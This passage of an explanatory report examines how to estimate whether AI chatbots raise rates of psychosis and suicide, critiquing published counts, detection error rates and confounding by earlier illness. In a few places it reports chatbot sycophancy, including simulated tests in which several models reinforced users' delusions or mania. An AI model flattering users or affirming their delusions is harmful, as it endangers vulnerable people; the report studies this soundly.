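Suppose that chatbots increase the number of first episodes by 5%, from 319,000 to 335,000 a year. Those roughly 16,000 additional episodes would be a serious harm. But if we know the background rate only to within 10%, the number expected without chatbots could be anywhere from 287,000 to 351,000, so a total of 335,000 would look normal.

Chance variation is too small to be the main difficulty. When cases occur independently, their number typically varies by about the square root of the expected number. For 319,200 expected cases, this is 565, and an increase of 16,000 is 28 times as large. The table shows how the two kinds of uncertainty change with the number of users.

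| Users | Expected first episodes a year | Added by a 5% rise | Typical chance variation | Effect of a 10% error in the background rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 319 | 16 | 18 | 32 |
| 12 million | 3,192 | 160 | 56 | 319 |
| 120 million | 31,920 | 1,596 | 179 | 3,192 |
| 1.2 billion | 319,200 | 15,960 | 565 | 31,920 |

Chance alone could hide a 5% rise in cases among 1.2 million users, but it hardly matters among 120 million. The error in the expected number of cases that comes from the background rate, however, grows in proportion to the number of users, as do the extra cases. In every row, this error is twice as large as the 5% rise, so doubling the number of users would not make the rise any easier to detect.

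An uncertainty of 10% is also optimistically low. Jongsma and colleagues' pooled rate has a 95% confidence interval of 22.0 to 31.7 per 100,000, or 264,000 to 380,000 first episodes. If the true background rate were 26.6, chatbots would have to cause more than 61,000 first episodes a year before the total rose above that range. Detecting even that increase would require a complete count of new cases among users, which nobody has. OpenAI has published percentages of users who show signs of psychosis in a given week, but these are not counts of new cases.

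The same applies to suicide. A 10% error in the background rate would change the expected number of deaths among users by 10,800 a year, twice the 5,400 that a 5% rise would add.

A wrong background rate can also create the appearance of harm. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested this kind of comparison on vaccine data from several medical databases. Without adjustment, the comparison produced false alarms up to 100% of the time in some scenarios. Adjusting for age and sex, and calculating the background rate around a visit to a doctor, reduced this to around 50%. The comparison missed real effects less than 10% of the time, but it used medical records. A count of chatbot cases from newspapers could easily produce false alarms and miss real effects.

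The expected number of cases can therefore explain why there are so many reports, but it cannot rule out harm. To detect a rise of 5% or even 20%, researchers need to compare groups whose illnesses they have counted the same way, so that an error in the background rate affects both groups alike.

### When a handful of cases is enough

A few cases can be strong evidence when almost none would have occurred by chance. Black and colleagues collected background rates, including one of 0.06 sudden deaths per 100,000 a year among Italians aged 12 to 35. At that rate, if a million people of that age received a vaccine, we would expect about 0.01 sudden deaths in the following week, so three would be extremely hard to attribute to coincidence.

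The expected number of cases has to be close to zero, and a low rate does not guarantee this. Even at 0.06 per 100,000, a group of 1.2 billion people would have 720 sudden deaths a year. The case of the Danish man who became manic after uploading his diary is striking partly because he had no history of mental illness. But even if only 200 million users are aged 18 to 24, about 88,000 of them would have their first psychotic episode each year anyway.

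A small group of known size is much more informative. Suppose a company gives a new chatbot to 10,000 people aged 60 to 64 and follows all of them for eight weeks. At a rate of 5.5 per 100,000 people a year, we would expect 0.08 first episodes. Two or more cases would occur by chance in only about one in 300 such trials, so two cases would justify stopping to investigate. Two cases reported in a newspaper among 1.2 billion users would be much weaker grounds for doing so, because nobody chose those two people in advance or checked on the other users.

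A few cases can also be informative when the illness is distinctive. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women around 1960, caused limb defects that were otherwise so rare that a few affected births were enough to raise the alarm. Nobody has shown that AI-associated psychosis is as distinctive. Psychiatrists had seen delusions without prominent hallucinations, the pattern that Au Yeung and colleagues describe, long before chatbots existed.

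Delusions about chatbots do not provide such a signature either. If 50 strangers in different countries adopted the same peculiar doctrine, in the same words, after talking to the same chatbot, that would be excellent evidence that the doctrine came from the chatbot, but it would not show that they would otherwise have been well.

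## Checking what published counts measure

The expected number of cases has to be compared with an observed number. By late 2026 several observed figures had been published, from 0.07% of users in a week to one person in 100,000 in a year. Much of the disagreement arises because the figures measure different things. To interpret any of them, we need to know the numerator (who counts as a case), the denominator (the group the cases came from), the period, and the ascertainment (how cases are noticed and recorded).

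### OpenAI's weekly percentages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Each share is the number of users OpenAI's own detection system flagged in a week, divided by everyone who used ChatGPT that week. The categories overlap, so adding the two shares would count some users twice.

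ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the reported shares amount to 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. Among 1.2 billion users, the same shares would be 840,000 and 1.8 million. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* dropped the word "possible" and reported that 0.07% of users "show signs" of psychosis or mania.

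Few of these people can be new cases. If chatbots had no effect, about 6,100 of 1.2 billion users would have a first psychotic episode in an average week, and 840,000 is nearly 140 times as many. Existing illness could account for all 840,000. If 4.8 million users already have a psychotic illness, as assumed earlier, fewer than one in five of them would need to show signs in a given week. OpenAI's percentage also doesn't show what caused the signs. It would include a man whose schizophrenia began in 1995, even if his chatbot had persuaded him to call his doctor.

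We also can't turn the weekly figure into a yearly one by multiplying by 52. The yearly share would be 3.6% if the system flagged different people every week, but still 0.07% if it flagged the same people every week.

The suicide figure needs similar care. About 2,100 of 1.2 billion users would die by suicide in an average week anyway, and the 1.8 million people with flagged conversations are more than 800 times that number. OpenAI also reports that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, whereas its share of users counts only explicit indicators.

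OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods improved. It later reported more than 900 million users a week in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) and more than one billion in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The February update contains no new percentages, and researchers were still citing the old ones in October 2026.

### False positives when a condition is rare

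A detection system misses some people who have the condition and flags some who don't (false positives). OpenAI has not published either error rate for the system behind the 0.07%. The technical companion to its announcement, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), reports how well the models respond to difficult conversations, not how often the detection system errs. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

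Most of the users the system flags could be false positives even if it is right about 99.95% of users who show no real signs of psychosis or mania. It would wrongly flag the other 0.05%, which is about 500 people in a million users. OpenAI's 0.07% corresponds to 700 flagged users per million, so only about 200 of them would show real signs.

The missed cases push the other way. The general relation is:

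share flagged = share ill × sensitivity + share well × false-positive rate

Sensitivity is the fraction of real cases that the system catches. The table applies the formula to a million users, 700 of whom are flagged. Its numbers are approximate.

| False-positive rate | False positives | Real cases flagged | All real cases, if the system catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 700 | 1,400 |
| 0.02% | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
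| 0.05% | 500 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.07% | 700 | 0 | 0 |

The published 0.07% is therefore compatible with a true share from zero to 0.14%, or higher if the system catches fewer than half of real cases. The suicide figure is somewhat more reliable, because a false-positive rate of 0.05% would account for only a third of the 0.15%.

Errors of this size could also create false trends. If OpenAI cut the system's false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.02%, the share of flagged users would drop from 0.07% to 0.04% without any change in users' health.

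False positives could even make heavy use look dangerous. OpenAI's footnote refers to flagged conversations, so the system may judge conversations one at a time. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 20,000, someone who has ten conversations a week has a 0.05% chance of being wrongly flagged that week, and someone who has a hundred has a 0.5% chance. A researcher who used these flags to compare the two groups would find ten times as much apparent psychosis among the heavier users, even if nobody in either group was ill.

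OpenAI could settle much of this by having clinicians judge a random mix of flagged and unflagged conversations without knowing which were which. The clinicians would not always agree, since those OpenAI asked whether chatbot responses on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

### What hospital staff write down

Hospital records have the advantage that a clinician has examined the patient. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, looking for words related to AI in notes written between 1 December 2022 and 15 April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes to discard incidental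 matches, which left 73 patients. Twenty-eight had used a chatbot in a way that seemed to worsen their psychosis, another 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for something neutral, such as finding recipes.

The researchers then sorted the first 28 cases by the chatbot's role, using the typology that Torous and his colleagues proposed. They classified 18 as amplifier cases, six as object cases and three as catalyst cases, and one fitted no category. Without the object cases, in which the chatbot may not have made anything worse, the total would fall from 28 to 22. Only the three catalyst cases would add to incidence, and they amount to 1.4 per 100,000 patients over more than three years.

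Twenty-eight of 215,712 patients is 0.013%. The researchers write that this prevalence "converges with" OpenAI's evidence, citing its figures of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. But 0.07% is more than five times 0.013%, and the closer figure, 0.01%, is a share of messages, which cannot confirm a share of patients.

The two counts would measure different things even if their percentages matched. OpenAI's count covered possible psychosis or mania, whatever the cause, among all users during one week. The Vanderbilt team looked for psychosis that a chatbot had apparently worsened, among people already receiving mental health care, over more than 40 months. Signs of psychosis must be far more common in such patients over 40 months than in the general public over a week. If the hospital had recorded every patient who discussed psychotic ideas with a chatbot, its percentage should have been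 much higher than OpenAI's.

The researchers also describe the 0.013% as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis. The 28 cases met that condition, but the denominator includes everyone who received mental health care. If one in 20 of those patients had a psychotic disorder, the share among that group would be 28 out of about 10,800, or 0.26%, 20 times as high.

In *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, Dolan (2026) takes the low percentage as a sign that such cases are rare, but it may only reflect how rarely staff write about chatbots. If staff recorded one case in 50, the true number would be 1,400, or 0.65% of patients. Some of the 28 might also have become just as ill without a chatbot, so we can't treat 28 as the minimum number of people harmed.

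The Danish search had similar limits. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard examined records from September 2022 to June 2025 for nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that they searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and a list of misspellings they had asked ChatGPT for. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 of those patients.

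Only 11 of the 38 cases mainly involved delusions. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, five involved eating disorders, and the rest included mania and compulsive checking. The 11 are a better starting point than the 38 for a count of AI-associated psychosis, which might also include some of the patients with mania.

The Danish figure of 38 out of 54,000 is 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's percentage. The match doesn't confirm OpenAI's figure, because the Danish one covers several kinds of harm among psychiatric patients over almost three years. Small percentages from unrelated counts can easily agree by accident, which is a reason to be cautious about the Vanderbilt comparison.

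The 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot make up 0.23% of all patients. If a fifth of the patients had used one, staff recorded it for roughly one user in 86. The hospitals did not routinely ask, and the search would have missed notes that mentioned only Gemini or Claude by name. Østergaard told Aarhus University that his team was seeing only "the tip of the iceberg", and he is probably right that most cases went unrecorded. But harmless use went unrecorded too. The notes described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as learning about their symptoms, and staff may be less inclined to record a helpful conversation than an alarming one. So neither 38 out of 126 nor 38 out of 54,000 measures the risk to chatbot users.

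In the Danish notes, staff recorded potentially harmful use more often over time, and Østergaard attributes part of this increase to their growing awareness. The effect of awareness can be large when most cases go unrecorded. If the number of patients with potentially harmful use stayed at 100 a year, and staff recorded 2% of them before newspapers covered the subject and 10% afterwards, the recorded number would rise from two to ten. Publicity can also prompt patients to come forward, as it did with the Danish man who had uploaded his diary.

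### The cases that followed GPT-4o

Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 appeared in notes written after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI has acknowledged that this model was sycophantic. Bergson and colleagues note the timing but state that their design cannot establish causation.

The study covered about 17.5 months before the release and 23 months after it. If cases had occurred at a constant rate, about 16 of the 28 would have fallen in the later period, and the chance of 24 or more doing so would have been about 1 in 900. But ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 900 million by February 2026. Suppose it averaged 100 million weekly users before the release and 500 million afterwards.

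| | Before GPT-4o | After GPT-4o | Cases expected after, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months observed | 17.5 | 23 | 16 |
| Months × average weekly users (millions) | 1,750 | 11,500 | 24 |
| Cases recorded | 4 | 24 | |

Growth in use alone would therefore produce about 24 cases after the release, the number the researchers found. The averages are rough, and use among patients in Tennessee may have grown more slowly than use worldwide. But staff would also have recorded more cases in the later period as their awareness grew. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model by August 2025, so about eight of the 23 months came after the change. The notes also named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases. This doesn't rule out harm from GPT-4o, but the dates of the cases aren't evidence of it.

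Simulated conversations provide better evidence about GPT-4o that does not depend on dates. In August 2026 Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between models and simulated users in crisis. GPT-4o and two models from other companies, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. Transluce tested the older models through the developer interface because the consumer apps no longer offered them, and the apps may have behaved differently. The results make it credible that chatbots of that period were more dangerous, but we still don't know how many more people fell ill, because the users were simulated.

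A high share of GPT-4o chats among known cases would also need to be compared with the model's share among other users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the logs of 19 people and attributes 81% of their chats to GPT-4o, though the model could not be estimated for nine of them. If GPT-4o also handled about 80% of everyone else's chats in the same months, the 81% would be unremarkable. The logs contain about 391,000 messages, which provide a lot of evidence about these conversations, but any estimate of how often such conversations happen would still be based on a sample of 19 people.

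### Asking people about their friends

A rare condition may affect too few survey respondents to count, so in his survey for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked respondents about their family, co-workers and 100 closest friends as well as themselves. He recruited readers without telling them the subject, so people with a story to tell were not especially likely to answer.

He received 4,156 responses, and 1.7% of respondents knew of at least one case. Alexander assumed that a typical respondent had 50 relatives and co-workers as well as the 100 friends:

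4,156 × 150 = 623,400 contacts

77 / 623,400 = about 1 in 8,000

He rounded this to one in 10,000 and, because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, treated it as a yearly incidence.

People may not be able to survey their 100 closest friends from memory, so Alexander also asked how many of their contacts had an identical twin or were named Michael. The answers implied that 0.3% had an identical twin, against a true figure of about 0.4%, and that 1.2% were named Michael, against 1.3% in the United States. These results are good for such a crude method and suggest that 150 is not wildly wrong.

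However, the checks don't test whether respondents can recognise psychosis. A person who is becoming psychotic may hide it or lose touch with friends, whereas being called Michael is neither hidden from friends nor a reason to lose touch with them. People with very few friends also appear on very few lists of closest friends, so the survey would tend to miss isolated people, who several researchers suspect are at particular risk.

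False positives, by contrast, inflate the count. If one respondent in 100 mistook a friend's odd enthusiasm for psychosis, that would produce about 42 of the 77 cases. Alexander's reading of the descriptions suggests that this is a real problem. Of the 66 people he could classify, 16 had only become eccentric and six did not seem psychotic at all, for example because they merely treated a chatbot as a romantic partner. Removing the same third from the 77 cases would leave about 51, or one in 12,000.

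The period is uncertain too. ChatGPT had been available since November 2022, and if the 77 cases accumulated over two years, the yearly rate would be half as high. Alexander lists other weaknesses, including that his readers are richer, better educated and keener on AI than most people. He also considers whether two readers might report the same friend. That would make the estimate less precise but not systematically too high, because the friend would appear twice among the contacts as well as twice among the cases.

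Alexander's stricter estimate of one in 100,000 is much less certain because it is based on only six descriptions, and chance could easily have made that number three or ten. He offers his figures as an order of magnitude because no one else had attempted an estimate, and they are reasonable for that purpose. They are estimates of how many people have friends who noticed something that looked like AI-associated psychosis.

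### People who come forward and cases in the press

Some collections of reported harms have no denominator. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them, invited accounts through a form on its website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed the responses it received between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026 in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026). After discarding duplicates, empty forms and accounts with too little detail, they kept 185 of 237 responses, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

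Pairs of raters with clinical experience found clear delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts. They initially agreed about this in 71% of cases, with a kappa of 0.52. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement, so 0.52 is only moderate. They agreed less about whether the account described a new mental illness, with a kappa of 0.35. The raters worked from short descriptions that nobody had checked against medical records.

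Everyone who filled in the form already believed a chatbot had done harm. People who thought a chatbot had played no part in their illness had no reason to write, and people who had never heard of the group could not have. Morrin and colleagues state that the accounts provide neither an estimate of prevalence nor evidence of causality. They call them preliminary signal detection, meaning that the accounts can show which kinds of harm deserve proper study. The accounts are valuable for that purpose. Four describe deaths by suicide, and 35 of the 102 with delusions include beliefs about persecution, which a search confined to messianic or romantic delusions would have missed.

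Dates are unreliable in a collection of this kind. Of the 86 accounts that gave a date, most placed the start of the harm between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues mention two possible explanations: the sycophantic update to GPT-4o that OpenAI acknowledged in April, and growth in the number of people using chatbots. But the form opened in August, when the subject was in the newspapers. People are more likely to report something recent, and someone whose troubles began in January 2026 had only weeks to recognise the problem and find the form. We should expect a peak around the opening date even if the same number of people came to harm every month.

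Press cases are selected differently. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News in English and French and screened the first 100 results for each query. This left 71 articles about 36 separate cases. The search covered November 2022 onward, but all the articles date from September 2025 to January 2026. The original newspaper reports from the spring and summer of 2025 are therefore missing, probably because the search engine ranked recent stories first.

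The percentages in this review are easy to misread. It reports suicide as the outcome in 35 of 61 "cases", or 57%, but there were only 36 cases, so the 61 must be articles. A death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. If ten of the 36 people had died by suicide, with an average of 3.5 articles each, and the other 26 had one article each, suicide would account for 57% of the articles but only 28% of the people. Several of the search queries also included the word "suicide". Chung and colleagues say that they studied reporting, not the underlying events, and that they have no denominator. Only one of the 61 articles drew mainly on police or medical documents, whereas 34 drew on chat logs or screenshots.

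Later authors can count the same people again. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists all 36 press cases as a single entry, "Case 13", and a review of 60 studies as "Case 14" in the same table. Adding up the published collections would count some well-known people several times, because the same person may have spoken to a newspaper, filled in a support group's form and appeared in a doctor's case report.

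### Questions to ask of a new count

The table sets out the counts in the form needed to compare them.

| Source | Cases | Denominator | Period | How cases came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, psychosis or mania | 0.07% with possible signs | ChatGPT users active in a week | One week | Detection system with unpublished error rates |
| OpenAI, suicide | 0.15% with explicit signs of possible planning or intent | ChatGPT users active in a week | One week | The same |
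| Vanderbilt | 28 patients | 215,712 mental health patients | December 2022 to April 2026 | Keywords in notes, a psychosis diagnosis and raters |
| Central Denmark | 38 patients, 11 with mainly delusions | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | September 2022 to June 2025 | Keywords in notes and raters |
| Astral Codex Ten | 77 people | 623,400 assumed contacts | Treated as one year | Readers' reports about people they know |
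| Morrin and colleagues | 185 accounts, 102 with delusions | None | Form open August 2025 to February 2026 | Volunteers on a support group's website |
| Chung and colleagues | 36 people in 71 articles | None | Articles from September 2025 to January 2026 | Google News |

None of these counts gives the incidence of psychosis among chatbot users, so none can go straight into a comparison with the 319,000 first episodes expected each year. Better counts will appear. Suppose that a hospital group announces 120 cases of AI-associated psychosis among 300,000 patients, twice as many as the year before. A careful reader would ask:

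1. What made someone a case? The 120 might include people who had delusions about AI but had never used a chatbot.
2. Who could have become a case? The 300,000 might be all patients, patients with psychosis, or patients who use chatbots, and the same 120 cases would mean something different for each group.
3. Does the date refer to the start of the illness or to the note? A patient who fell ill in 2024 may first mention a chatbot in 2026.
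4. Did the search change? If the hospitals added a question about chatbots to their admission form in the second year, the number could double without any additional illness.
5. How many of the cases are mistakes? The 120 cases are 0.04% of patients, so wrongly classifying one patient in 5,000 would account for half of them.
6. Has anyone counted these patients before, perhaps in a press report or an earlier study of the same hospitals?
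7. How many cases would the same method find for something that probably does little harm? The hospitals could search their notes for patients whose psychosis seemed to worsen while they were using a search engine or watching television. If raters found nearly as many of those, after allowing for how many patients use each technology and how often staff mention it, most of the 120 might be the ordinary result of looking for a popular technology in the lives of people who are ill.

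## Allowing for illness that came before chatbot use

Many of the people in the published counts had been ill before they used a chatbot heavily. Harmless chatbots can look dangerous if people who are already ill are more likely to use them heavily. But if chatbots mainly harm vulnerable people, dismissing every case with a psychiatric history will miss most of the harm.

### Who uses chatbots heavily

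*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The analysis covered 952 of them, after excluding 44 who failed an attention check and seven who left too many questions blank. Everyone completed a 21-item screening questionnaire about experiences that can precede psychosis and how distressing they were. The 267 people (28%) who scored 20 or more for distress formed the elevated-risk group.

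About 90% of this group and 88% of the others had used generative AI at some time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The groups differed more in how they used it. The percentages below cover only people who had used generative AI and answered the question.

| | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used it several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 (1.71–3.83) |
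| Started six or more conversations a day | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.10 (1.36–3.25) |
| Had used it on the day of the survey | 42.7% | 30.5% | 1.70 (1.25–2.32) |
| Spent more than 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 (0.84–2.08) |
| Saw an AI system as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 (2.24–4.24) |

The abstract lists sessions of more than 30 minutes among the kinds of intensive use that were significantly more common in the elevated-risk group. The results do not support this, since the interval for session length includes 1. It also includes 2, so the survey doesn't rule out a real difference. A threshold of 30 minutes is also too low to identify the all-night conversations described in many reports of harm.

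A high score on the questionnaire is not a diagnosis. Researchers found 44.2 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people a year at ages 18 to 24. Even if every episode occurred among the 28% with high scores, only about one in 630 of them would become psychotic in a given year. People who meet clinical criteria for high risk are much more likely to develop psychosis. *Influence of cannabis use on incidence of psychosis* followed 334 of them for two years, and 16.2% developed it.

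Buck and Maheux also asked about delusion-like experiences with AI. In the elevated-risk group, 17.8% agreed that they had discovered hidden truths about the world through AI, compared with 3.6% of the others. The comparison is partly circular, because people who report unusual beliefs on one questionnaire are likely to report them on another. The survey also can't show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. Still, its results make selection into use a serious possibility, and its percentages allow a rough estimate of how much apparent harm selection could produce.

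### How harmless chatbots could appear dangerous

Suppose chatbots have no effect on anyone. Of a million users, 28% are vulnerable and have a yearly risk of 100 per 100,000, while the rest have a yearly risk of 10 per 100,000. Heavy use means using a chatbot several times a day, and it is as common in each group as in the survey.

| | Heavy users | Lighter users |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people | 61,600 | 218,400 |
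| Everyone else | 71,280 | 648,720 |
| New cases among vulnerable people | 61.6 | 218.4 |
| New cases among everyone else | 7.1 | 64.9 |
| Incidence per 100,000 a year | 51.7 | 32.7 |

The relative risk for heavy users is 51.7 / 32.7, or about 1.6, even though no chatbot has harmed anyone. The risk differs because vulnerable people make up 46% of heavy users but only 25% of lighter users.

The tenfold risk is an assumption. If vulnerable people had only three times the risk of others, the relative risk for heavy users would be about 1.3. The relative risk could not exceed 1.84 even if every case occurred among vulnerable people, because they are only 1.84 times as common among heavy users. If exposure meant seeing a chatbot as a therapist, the tenfold risk would produce a relative risk of about 1.7, somewhat higher than for heavy use.

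A relative risk of 3 would therefore need further explanation, which could still be selection. The 28% include people with mild suspicions as well as a few who are close to a breakdown, and those few may use chatbots far more than the rest.

Selection could be even stronger for suicide. Suppose that 5% of users have attempted suicide before, that their risk of dying by suicide is 20 times that of other users, and that 30% of them confide in a chatbot, compared with 10% of other users. People who confide in chatbots would then be about twice as likely to die by suicide as users who don't, even if the conversations had no effect.

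### Why earlier illness does not rule out causation

A chatbot could have caused a psychotic episode even if the person was already ill, because an event can have several causes that all have to be present. People often respond to a reported case by pointing out the earlier illness, but this would refute only the claim that the chatbot made a healthy person psychotic.

*The causal pie model* illustrates this with a light at home, which needs a bulb, wiring, a closed switch, a power grid and a source of power. The light goes out if any one is missing, so each is fully a cause. The idea comes from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, whose definition of a cause in *Educational note* includes anything that produces an effect "alone or in conjunction with other causes". Daniel's earlier anxiety and his chatbot's replies could both have been necessary for his breakdown in March.

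Earlier illness can be both a confounder and an effect modifier, meaning that it changes how much a chatbot affects someone. *Sufficient component cause simulations* explains that any factor an exposure needs in order to cause an illness will modify the exposure's effect. If chatbots can cause psychosis only in people with a particular vulnerability, a study of everyone else will find no effect.

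Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a mechanism in which a user's vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to state falsehoods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says chatbots may interact with existing mental health problems, but describes the evidence as limited because studies are small and none follows people for long.

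The proportion of cases with earlier illness is a poor test of such claims. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 heavy users, 10,000 have been mentally ill before. Without chatbots, the yearly risk of a psychotic episode would be 1% for those 10,000 and 0.01% for the others.

| | Chatbots are harmless | They double the risk of people with earlier illness | They cause 100 episodes in people who were well |
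|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes in people with earlier illness | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Episodes in people without it | 9 | 9 | 109 |
| Total | 109 | 209 | 209 |
| Share of cases with earlier illness | 92% | 96% | 48% |

In the second column of figures, chatbots cause nearly half of the episodes, and 96% of the patients have a psychiatric history. The share would be 92% if chatbots had caused none of the episodes, so a high share doesn't prove that they had no effect. A much lower share, as in the last column, would suggest that chatbots had harmed people who were previously well, provided that we knew the expected share and had counted everyone in the same way.

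Comparing heavy users with light users who have the same psychiatric history would reveal more. If 10,000 such light users had 100 episodes, the 200 episodes among the heavy users would point to a doubling of risk, as long as the two groups were alike in other ways. Everyone in both groups would already have been ill, so prior illness couldn't explain the difference.

Researchers have made such comparisons for cannabis. *The Mental Health Risks of Adolescent Cannabis Use* describes three explanations for the drug's association with psychosis, which could also apply to chatbots: cannabis triggers illness in vulnerable people, ill people use it to relieve their symptoms, or something else makes both more likely. Cécile Henquet and colleagues followed 2,437 people aged 14 to 24 for four years in *Prospective cohort study of cannabis use, predisposition for psychosis, and psychotic symptoms*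 (2005). *Should Burden of Disease Estimates Include Cannabis Use as a Risk Factor* reports that the more cannabis participants used, the more likely they were to have psychotic symptoms, and that cannabis users who had symptoms at the start were much more likely to have them four years later than users who had none.

The study of people at clinical high risk, however, found no association between cannabis use at the start of the study and later psychosis. About 54 of the 334 participants became psychotic. If half of the participants had used cannabis, chance could have hidden an increase in risk of about 50%. Cannabis might also have acted earlier, by helping to bring some participants into the high-risk group. A study of chatbot users who already had symptoms could miss early harm for the same reason.

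Both roles of earlier illness can distort the same result. If heavy use doubled vulnerable people's risk and had no effect on anyone else, the heavy users in the example of a million users would have 130.3 cases instead of 68.7, so chatbots would have multiplied their cases by 1.9. But a simple comparison with lighter users would give a relative risk of 3.0, because selection would contribute a further factor of 1.6. Comparing heavy and lighter users separately within each group would give the correct relative risks of 2 among vulnerable people and 1 among everyone else.

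### Comparing the shares with earlier illness

Published shares range from under a tenth to nine in ten, mostly because researchers recruited people differently and defined earlier illness differently.

| Source | Earlier illness | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Morrin and colleagues, accounts by the people affected | Any psychiatric diagnosis | 52 of 95 (54.7%) |
| The same accounts | A psychotic disorder | 8 of 95 (8.4%) |
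| Morrin and colleagues, accounts by relatives and others | Any psychiatric diagnosis | 8 of 90 (8.9%) |
| Astral Codex Ten | Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or another psychotic illness | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |
| Vanderbilt | Past psychiatric medication | 25 of 28 (89.3%) |
| Vanderbilt | An earlier psychotic episode | 11 of 28 (39.3%) |

Morrin and colleagues report earlier illness in 32.4% of the accounts that the Human Line Project collected. This is almost certainly too low, because the form for relatives and others had no question about diagnoses, and the eight diagnoses in their accounts were mentioned unprompted. If earlier illness was as common in those accounts as in the first-hand ones, the overall share would be about 55%.

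Someone with a long history of schizophrenia may also attribute a new episode to the illness and never look for such a group, while someone who had always been well has more reason to look for an outside cause. This would lower the share of people in the group who had earlier psychosis.

In the Astral Codex Ten survey, "no previous risk factors" meant only that the respondent had not mentioned any. The share of cases with an earlier psychotic illness also depends on who counts as a case. It rises from 32% to 43% (19 of 44) without the 16 people who had merely become eccentric. Of the remaining 44 people, 86% had an earlier psychotic illness or another known risk factor.

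All the Vanderbilt patients had received mental health care, so it was almost certain that a high share would have taken medication in the past. The share was 94.1% among patients with psychosis who had used AI for something neutral, and 85.7% among those who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. The 89.3% figure is therefore weak evidence about who is vulnerable to chatbots.

Past medication also doesn't mean past psychosis, since it includes drugs such as antidepressants. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, so at least 14 had a history of medication but no earlier episode. First episodes were much less common in the other groups (17.6% of the neutral users and 28.5% of those with delusions about AI). The Vanderbilt researchers suggest that early psychosis may make people especially vulnerable to chatbots. Clinicians may also look harder for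 a trigger in a first episode, which would make them more likely to record that a chatbot made it worse.

### Adjusting for earlier illness

To adjust for earlier illness, researchers can compare heavy and lighter users separately among people who were already ill and people who weren't, then combine the results. In the example with harmless chatbots, vulnerable people have a rate of 100 per 100,000 however much they use chatbots, and everyone else has a rate of 10. The adjusted relative risk is therefore 1, so the apparent increase disappears. When there are too many characteristics to divide people into groups, researchers can use statistical models to make the same adjustment.

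Paquin (2024), in *Trajectories of Adolescent Media Use and their Associations with Psychotic Experiences*, used data on 1,226 young people followed from five months to 23 years of age. McGill University's *Study finds weak link between adolescent media use and psychotic experiences* reports that the link was weak and that childhood difficulties, including poor mental health, largely explained it. By contrast, in a 15-year study of 50,465 Swedish conscripts, described in *The Mental Health Risks of Adolescent Cannabis Use*, the association between cannabis and schizophrenia remained after adjustment.

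Adjustment is only as good as the information about earlier illness. Suppose medical records identify half of the vulnerable people in the example, and the other half have never seen a doctor about their symptoms. Adjusting for the records would reduce the relative risk from 1.6 to about 1.3. Researchers could truthfully report that they had adjusted for psychiatric history, but harmless chatbots would still appear to raise the risk by more than a quarter.

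The information also has to predate the heavy use. Paquin could adjust for difficulties that came before adolescents' media use, but adjusting for the symptom scores in Buck and Maheux's survey might remove part of any harm from the estimate.

### Negative controls

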